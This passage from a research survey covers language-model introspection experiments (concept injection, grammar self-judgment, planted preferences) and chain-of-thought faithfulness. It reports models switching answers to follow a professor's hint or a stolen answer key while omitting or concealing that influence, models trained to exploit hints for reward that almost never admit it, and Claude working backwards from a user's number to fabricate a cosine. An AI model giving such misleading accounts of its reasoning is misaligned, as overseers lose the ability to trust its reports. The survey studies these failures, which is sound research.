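Some evidence suggests that a model's activations also carry information about individual attempts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that features of the question predicted success across different questions about as well as activations did. But activations still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty cannot do.

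Both studies used a classifier to extract this information from the model's activations, so the information may not affect the percentage the model gives when a user asks how sure it is.

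## Detecting and reporting internal states

A model's reports about its activations are hard to check because experimenters rarely know exactly what a given state represents. One solution is to add a known pattern to the activations. The experimenter then knows what a correct report would be, and the conversation contains no clue to it. Researchers still disagree about whether a model that gives the correct report has introspected.

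### Four definitions of introspection

Suppose a researcher adds the pattern for "ocean" to a model's activations while the model is writing about office furniture. The model keeps mentioning waves and tides, rereads its text, and concludes that it must be thinking about the ocean. As in the temperature experiment, the internal state caused the report through the text. Comşa and Shanahan would count this as introspection, but *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* would not, since an outsider could read the same text.

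If the researcher simply asks the model what it is thinking about and it answers "the ocean", the model appears to have privileged access, because nobody could have guessed this answer from the prompt. But the answer still doesn't meet the definition Lindsey uses, which requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state through a route inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered the state as its own before describing it. Here, the model may have begun with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the pattern may then have made "the ocean" the most likely continuation.

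This explanation is less plausible when the researcher asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. The pattern for "ocean" makes words about the sea more likely, but there is no obvious reason it should make "yes" more likely. If the model answers yes when the pattern is added and no when it isn't, some part of the network has probably detected that the state is unusual. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence for the last condition.

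Singh and colleagues think even this would not establish introspection in the strong sense. They require a second-order representation, a state whose content concerns another state, such as "my normal processing was disturbed". Injection might make the activations unusually large, and a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever their size passed a threshold. The rule would be accurate and causally connected to the state without representing it as a state of the network. Since the rule and a genuine monitor could give identical answers, Singh and colleagues think settling the question will eventually require evidence about how the network is organised inside.

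### Judging grammar

Linguists rely on a kind of introspection when they ask people whether a sentence sounds right. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether this method works on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Language is a convenient subject because researchers can measure what a model prefers without asking it. For two sentences such as S₁ = "The cats sleep" and S₂ = "The cats sleeps", the direct preference is

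log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, and measured how strongly it preferred one reply to the other.

After the researchers accounted for similarity between models, a model's replies matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched another model's. Their objection to *Looking Inward* rests on this result. Every model judged grammar better than chance, so misunderstanding the questions cannot be the whole explanation. But on 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's replies and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. When a model had a twin trained the same way from a different random starting point, its replies matched the twin's preferences about as well as its own. The researchers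 found the same when models chose the next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

Unlike the models in *Looking Inward*, these 21 were not trained to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. The questions were also about English rather than the model itself. A model that has learned the rules of grammar can identify the correct sentence without using its own probabilities, so the correlation may be low partly because the models answered from their knowledge of grammar.

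### Injecting a concept

Lindsey first published the best-known test of access to internal states, concept injection, in 2025. To find the pattern for a word, Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and records the activations at one layer just before the reply begins. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a concept vector:

v_c = a_c − ā,

where a_c stands for the activations for concept c and ā for the average. In the test itself, software changes the activations h at that layer to

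h + αv_c

for every token from just before the question to the end of the reply. The number α sets the strength of the injection.

The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the network and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A reply counts as a success if it is coherent, says yes, and then names the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "ocean" could infer the injection from its own text.

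Of nine Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Neither gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

In one failed trial, the model responded to an injection of "ocean" with, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the reply, but the model did not report it correctly. Stronger injections overwhelmed the model, as when it responded to "vegetables" by writing that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model denied noticing anything, wrote the word in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then changed its answer.

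Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also wasn't saying yes just so that it could talk about the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

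The explanation in the prompt helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. Post-training also seems to matter, since none of the base models Lindsey tested detected injections more often than it gave false alarms.

### Did you mean to say that?

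Lindsey also ran a test without asking the model to look for anything inside itself. Developers can write the start of an assistant's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as the reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that, and the model usually said the word was an accident.

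Lindsey then ran the same conversation with the vector for "bread" added to the activations for the original sentence. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the prefilled word did not have this effect. The visible text was identical each time, so the model must have been using activations from before the word appeared.

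This need not mean that the model keeps a record of what it intended to say. The vector may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that later computation using those activations treated "bread" as a natural reply. The vector need not have replaced the sentence, since in a separate test Opus 4.1 could both name a word injected over a sentence and copy the sentence exactly. The prefill effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, at a layer where injection had worked less well in the main experiment, so the prefill effect and the main experiment's results probably depend on different mechanisms.

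### Noticing something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection up to 54% of the time, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 32%. Neither gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Both were much worse at naming the concept, getting it right at most 14% of the time at any layer.

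The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", the guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect related guesses such as "river" or "beach" after an injection of "ocean".

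Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and arrive at the concept's name in some other way. In one test they made the model say the concept word, for example "Bread", before the question about injected thoughts. This helped it name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6% to 24%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was 11 percentage points. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came later, after 43 words on average for one of the layers, possibly because the vector takes time to outweigh the model's tendency to say "apple".

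In another test, the injection stopped before the reply began. Qwen detected it nearly as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at layer 50 or later. This suggests that at those layers the vector was supplying the word while the model wrote. At layers 20 to 40, which include the layers with the strongest evidence for detection, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Continued injection therefore cannot explain the correct names there, although traces of the earlier injection might still have favoured the right word.

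Some of Qwen's yes answers about injected thoughts must come from a tendency to agree with such questions. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where it reported its own injections more often than another model's, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of introspection, because Qwen said yes more often to the question about its own injections than to any of the others.

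### Less certain, or aware?

The online post *Introspection or entropy?* explains the yes answers without assuming that the model detects anything. Injection disturbs the network and makes the model less certain, so its probabilities become more even and their entropy rises. A model that would have said no then becomes more likely to say yes.

Lindsey's check with unrelated questions could miss this effect. Let d be the network's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If those are the only possible answers and the temperature is 1, the probability of yes is

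1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose d, the log-odds of yes, is −4 for the question about injected thoughts and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?" If injection adds 5 to both, the probability of yes rises from 2% to 73% on the first question, but only to 0.7% on the second. The same shift therefore changes the model's more likely answer only on the first question.

The post therefore compared the shifts in d across 14 open models. On average, injection moved answers to the question about injected thoughts no further towards yes than it moved answers to factual questions (difference 0.01, 95% interval −0.14 to +0.16). But this difference varied widely between models, from about +4.1 for a small Qwen model to −2.8 for a larger one. Injection also pushed several models towards no on questions such as whether the Earth is round, which fits a loss of confidence better than a bias towards yes.

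A further test used a prompt about an injected thought of oceans while the injected vector was for an unrelated concept, such as masquerades. No model answered yes significantly more often when the concepts matched than when they differed. The post interprets this as a failure of introspection. Lederman and Mahowald would also predict this result, since a model that detects only that something is unusual cannot tell the two cases apart.

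However, loss of confidence is unlikely to be the full explanation. In the two large models that Lederman and Mahowald studied, injection made yes *less* likely relative to no on ordinary questions whose answer was no. Shrinking d towards zero can make yes as likely as no, but not more likely. A general loss of confidence also would not help a model identify where an injection took place.

### Finding the altered word

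In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect and locate a change to its own activations. Their prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers added a concept vector to the activations at one of the words, or at none, and the model had to answer with the altered word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not look for evidence in text it had already written.

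| Model | Found the altered word | Said "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The scores are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and results varied widely between them. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly said "none" on only 13% of the unaltered trials. The experiment also used only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, so a random concept would probably be harder to locate.

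They then looked for the parts of the network responsible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, had already proposed a two-stage process. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, some features in the earlier layers respond to the injection and suppress later features that normally make the model answer no, so it answers yes. The paper by Macar and colleagues also describes a tension between introspection and refusal in many current models, which would make sense if training a model to refuse requests also strengthens the tendency to answer no.

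Macar and colleagues found these features with a separately trained approximation of part of the network, which might not work exactly as the original does. Zou and colleagues instead changed the network's own attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A small group of heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which word it chose. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one word with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the second word. When they reset the first group to its normal outputs, the model said "none" more often, even if the later heads still carried the injection's location.

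There is a causal path from the injection to the answer, though it may be a simple one. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and altered the activations for one of them. Before the network had any training, a linear probe on later activations could identify the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, the probe reached 98% while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model answered correctly 90% of the time when the injection was at the first layer, but only 38% of the time when an injection of the same relative strength was made six layers later.

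An injection therefore leaves a trace of its location that even a random network passes on, and the model learns to use this trace during training. Rubin and colleagues point out that a model can learn this without gaining any broader ability to inspect its own computation, such as the ability to explain its reasoning. They also say they have not established whether the model's answer relies on the same trace as the probe.

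### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial is either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly, but did not alter its activations.

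Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also often reported an injected thought when the researchers had manipulated only the prompt. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 49% of the trials with manipulated prompts, compared with 11% of those with real injections and 0% of normal trials. The models had only two answers to choose from, neither of which was correct for a manipulated prompt. When Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts.

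They responded differently to the two cases, though. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B attributed 40% of real injections to an injection and 38% to the prompt. For manipulated prompts, the figures were 17% and 28%, and it usually reported no interference. When it did report interference, it attributed it to an injection 52% of the time after a real one and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. The results varied a lot between concepts, and a difference of this size is too small to establish what happened on a particular trial.

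The same paper also compared models with classifiers that see only the input in a second experiment, and the result was similar to the one described earlier for labels drawn from Llama's activations. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had asked models to predict how strongly their activations favoured a fact they knew, such as Paris being the capital of France, or a false alternative in the prompt, such as Rome. The models chose the right one of three levels 42–54% of the time. Classifiers that received only the initial representations of two of the names, and never saw the false claim, matched or beat them at 48–57%. Injection experiments do not have this weakness, because the text contains nothing that could reveal the answer.

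Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell injections from prompts. They also concede that their test could not settle whether models introspect. A model might pass by recognising some telltale sign of injection, and a model that does monitor its states might fail because it knows what state it is in but not where the state came from. They do not offer a direct test for second-order representations, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

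Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can itself be introspection. They consider Lindsey's criteria met if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report does not just translate the vector directly into words. This seems to read the criteria correctly, since they do not require a model to know the cause of its state. But a simple alarm could pass the same tests, so passing them does not meet the stronger demand for second-order representations.

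Some models' answers depend on changes to their activations even when the text stays the same, but their ability to report these changes is unreliable. Opus 4.1 missed or misnamed about four in five injected concepts under the best conditions, and the open models' results vary with the layer and strength of the injection and the wording of the question. Training can make detection much more reliable. Singh and colleagues cite a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, although such training may create a new mechanism rather than reveal an existing one.

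Success with one kind of state may not carry over to another. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. A result like this cannot rule out a small effect, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends stating how large an undetected effect could be, as well as reporting that the difference was not statistically significant.

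### Changing a state on purpose

Models might be able to control their internal states as well as report them. In Lindsey's last experiment, the model was told to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched the vector for that word. All the Claude models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words when told not to think about it.

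In Opus 4.1 the word's representation faded by the final layer, so the model could represent the word without being about to write it. Lindsey notes that this may not require introspection. The prompt names the word, and a model ordinarily represents aquariums when given an instruction about them.

Aoki and colleagues removed that help by adapting neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their own brain activity from a live signal. Typically, someone looks at a picture and tries to make a circle on the screen grow, without knowing what pattern of brain activity controls it. Instead of looking at a picture, the model had to repeat a fixed sentence 50 times, and it received a score from 0 to 100 after each repetition. For one set of sentences, the score came from a probe that measured how positive the model's activations were, but nobody told the model this. Other runs rewarded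 the opposite or used random scores.

The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models, with separate runs for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth. In the sentiment runs, activations at the middle layer became more positive whichever way the researchers set the score, so most of that change was not a response to the reward. Across all the runs, 45 of 120 tests comparing opposite rewards showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6.

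Forty-five significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, but they may not all reflect control. More than half came from the sentiment runs. If the activations drift towards positive sentiment without any control by the model, a score that rewards positivity will rise and the opposite score will fall. Rising scores are good news, and reading good news could make the activations more positive even if the model cannot identify what the score measures.

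## Explaining why it gave an answer

When an assistant recommends one flat over another and the user asks why, it usually gives a sensible reason, such as the quieter street. That reason may be true of the flat but have had no effect on the recommendation. Users can't tell from the explanation alone, because the model can use the same words for a reason that influenced its answer and one it made up afterwards. Experimenters therefore introduce a known cause, as Lindsey did with injected concepts.

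### A professor's opinion

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) includes an example in which a model answers an exam question about which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chooses A, Mississippian. When the experimenter adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, Hohokam, the model switches to B. Since the rest of the question is the same, the professor's opinion is very probably the cause. In one response, the model writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it falsely writes that the Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders and doesn't mention the professor. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, so they would count the second response as unfaithful.

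Miles Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt began with several solved multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Models such as GPT-3.5 then chose A more often on a new question and wrote step-by-step arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but later studies used the same design.

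A model can also change its answer at random or because of a trivial difference in wording. Chua and Evans found that this happened on about 1–5% of questions, while their cues typically changed 10–30% of answers. A few of the changes in any such study are therefore unrelated to the cue.

### How often reasoning models mention the hint

Reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, did better on this test than earlier chat models. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it had switched its answer, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, did so in 7%. Another language model judged the responses and counted only those that made clear the professor's opinion had changed the answer. Scores were much lower for other cues. When R1 followed a black square printed next to one option, it acknowledged this 25% of the time. When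 the user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", all the models gave the objection as their reason for switching in close to 0% of cases.

Training may explain the difference between the two kinds of model. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looked like, whereas developers usually trained earlier chat models with a second model that scored the whole response. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as such a scorer, and it preferred the responses that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because none of these developers used GPT-4o as their scorer.

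Yanda Chen and colleagues found lower rates using six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it followed it, and R1 in 39%. Models that learned in further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young then ran the same kind of experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. Hints moved the models to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate was 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was almost unrelated to model size. So it is no longer accurate to say that reasoning models usually leave such influences out.

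R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the studies. The choice of judge alone can change the result greatly. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any response that contained certain phrases, such as "professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

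| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

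The large gap for the professor is probably because a model can mention an opinion without disclosing that it followed it. It might mention the professor's view, state that it will work out the question independently, and then use a strained argument to reach the professor's answer. The low score in the top row may also be partly an artefact. That hint changed only about 11% of answers, so random changes probably make up a larger share of its cases. In those cases the hint had no effect, so an accurate explanation need not mention it.

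Users often see only the final answer, where models acknowledge the hint much less often. By a rough count of keywords, Young found that 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 55.4% of 10,506 similar cases referred to the hint only in the chain of thought and 11.8% in neither place. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so some final answers may have left out the hint because they were short. Asking the models directly what had influenced their answers would be a better test of whether they conceal the hint's influence.

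*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models disclose a reason that researchers have inserted into their chain of thought. For example, an inserted line might tell the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have adopted his name. The inserted reasons influenced the models' answers, but the models did not disclose them.

### What an omission shows

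In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation can leave something out without being false. Any short text must omit most of what happens in a network with billions of weights. They tested three small models that failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. When they replaced the written reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. The reasoning had therefore contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. Further tests showed that the hint affected the answer partly by changing what the model wrote.

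This shows that the text influenced the answer, but a text can help cause an answer and still explain it badly. The sentence about the Hohokam and the temple mounds may well have made option B more likely once the model had written it, but a user who wants to know why the model chose B still needs to know about the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, at least one of 16 responses from Google's Gemma-3-4B mentioned it close to 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single responses are merely incomplete. But the result would be about the same if each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%), and a user normally reads only one response. Extra samples made little difference for hints in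 metadata or black squares.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model, but they recommend keeping it for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and they too want to check it with other methods.

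### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes find the cause of an answer by looking inside the network instead of planting a cause themselves. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 when it has to answer immediately. One path estimated the sum at around 92. A parallel path determined that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

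When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it is not what the network had just done. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums directly, with no description of a method to follow.

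Claude could in principle have used the activations from the calculation to explain how it added the numbers. But hardly any training text describes addition by two parallel paths, so Claude would have predicted that text less well by describing those paths accurately than by describing the schoolbook method. We should therefore expect the same mismatch wherever the network does something differently from the way people usually explain it.

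Tracing also showed Claude working backwards from a hint planted in the prompt. Claude had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine. The user mentioned having got 4, so Claude divided 4 by 5 internally and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested number, Claude's working led to the new number instead. In an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the network did compute the square root, and wrong suggestions did not change the result. These are a few hand-picked examples from an old model, and Anthropic notes that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

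### Explanations that help to predict the next answer

Hint tests yield fewer cases to examine as models improve, because better models follow fewer misleading hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model's behavior. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. If the explanation is true, a reader should be able to predict that the model will judge a much younger patient differently.

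The researchers had other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation. If a₀ is their accuracy without it and a₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% scores 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The explanations were therefore informative, but even the best left most of the errors uncorrected.

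Any sensible explanation might help a little, so Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers see this as evidence of privileged access. The result shows that a model's explanations contain something specific to that model, which most of the self-predictions in *Strangers to Themselves* did not. But the same training could lead a model both to give weight to age and to mention age in its explanations, without the explanations drawing on the particular decision. Another model would write about the factors it gives weight to itself, and these would predict the first model less well.

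Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The second choice contradicts its stated principle, but both choices fit a preference for sparing women. Hidden preferences like this were not the usual reason explanations misled. When models judged whether someone had a high income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age.

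The largest commercial models did not score consistently better than smaller ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), however, found that larger models were clearly better at a related test, writing an edit that changes their own answer. There is therefore unlikely to be a single measure of how well models explain themselves, and developers have not agreed on one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness differently and that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests.

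### Preferences that nobody stated

A hint is part of the prompt, so a model can acknowledge it by rereading the text. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted causes in the weights instead. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. A character prefers the option with the higher total

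w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, on a common scale, and wᵢ is the weight. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −80, raising the ceiling from the bottom of the scale (0) to the top (1) lowers a condo's total by 80.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. The weights they estimated from each model's new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The stated weights correlated with those estimated from the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

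The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge of what people like. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, before fine-tuning, and their answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also could not have worked out the weights from a transcript of their own choices, because they did not see those choices when they gave the reports.

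With a correlation of 0.54, the reports still account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest that anyone has measured in people (about 0.80). The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. That result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what a character like Jean Valjean would want in a cereal could guide both the choices and the reports.

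Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might also have taught the models to state the right weights without drawing on the process that makes the choices. Introspection and this kind of learning would produce the same correlation, so more tests of accuracy would not tell them apart.

### Do the choice and the report have the same source?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau looked for the difference inside the network. They count a report as introspection only if it is accurate and the process it describes caused the report. They repeated the training on open Qwen3 models, adding small adapters that learned the characters' choices. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to report accurately.

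In a tuned version of that model, the choices matched the intended preferences long before the reports became accurate. Early in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was already 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers trained it only on choices, so the improvement in its reports was a side effect.

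Removing parts of the adapter layer by layer suggested why. In the later version, the information about preferences sat five or six layers nearer the input. The researchers think the network already has machinery for putting facts into words, which can only use what earlier layers have made available. They tested this idea on the 14-billion-weight model, which had learned the choices but could not report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Training only later layers did not help.

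Atkinson and colleagues tested whether choices and reports used the same information by teaching the early and late versions each one new character at a time. This produced 32 matched pairs of models that all chose well, though only those built on the late version reported accurately. For each part of the newly trained weights, they estimated how much it contributed to the choice and how much to the report. They compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts contribute in the same proportions and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36.

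These similarity scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task came back. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect. If a model stored Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings twice, once for choosing and once for talking, changing one copy would not change the other, and the report would be right only because the two happened to agree. Shared parts are evidence that the same preference guides the choice and produces the report.

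Such a report would meet the researchers' definition even if the model had not observed itself choosing. The model may have learned a fact about Macbeth and used it both to choose and to explain the choice, much as a person who knows that a friend hates olives can order for the friend and explain the order. The prompts encourage this by telling the model to imagine being the character. Showing that the report meets Lindsey's stricter definition, which requires the model to register the state as its own, would require further evidence.

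The setting is also very narrow, because each preference is a sum of five terms that the researchers wrote, whereas an assistant's reasons for recommending a flat may have no such simple form. A version of Google's Gemma-4-31B that reported accurately showed a similar shift towards earlier layers, but its reports did not lag behind its choices in the same way. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a single score isn't enough to determine whether a particular model's report is accurate. Within the early version of the 32-billion-weight model, reports tended to be more accurate for characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38. A low score is even less informative, because a model might describe its preference correctly through a separate process.

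## Predicting how an environment responds

A company that wants an AI agent to learn its ordering software may not want the agent practising on real orders. A language model could simulate the software instead, reading each command and writing what the software would return, much as ChatGPT simulated a Linux terminal for Degrave. The simulated responses are easier to check than a model's reports about itself, because an experimenter can run the real software and compare.

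### One step of a small database

As in the game with the door and the key, a transition T turns the state s and the action a into the next state, s′. A second rule, O, determines the response, o:

s′ = T(s, a) and o = O(s, a).

Suppose a shop has three lamps in stock and two open orders, order 17 for three lamps and order 18 for one. When an employee ships an order, the software marks it as shipped, records the time and subtracts the goods from the stock. It also lists any product with no stock left as sold out. The employee now enters "ship order 17".

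| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order 17, status | Open | Shipped |
| Order 17, time of shipping | Empty | 14:32:07 |
| Lamp, number in stock | 3 | 0 |
| Lamp, listing | On sale | Sold out |
| Order 18, status | Open | Open |

The response is "Order 17 shipped." The command does not mention lamps, but two of the four changes are to the lamp's record. A simulator that misses those two changes can still write the right response. Its mistake shows only when the employee ships order 18 and the simulator sends out a lamp the shop does not have.

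The shipping time, however, comes from the clock, so a simulator given only the database and the command can only guess it. A complete description therefore needs a third input, ξ, for anything else the software obtains while it runs, so that s′ = T(s, a; ξ) and o = O(s, a; ξ).

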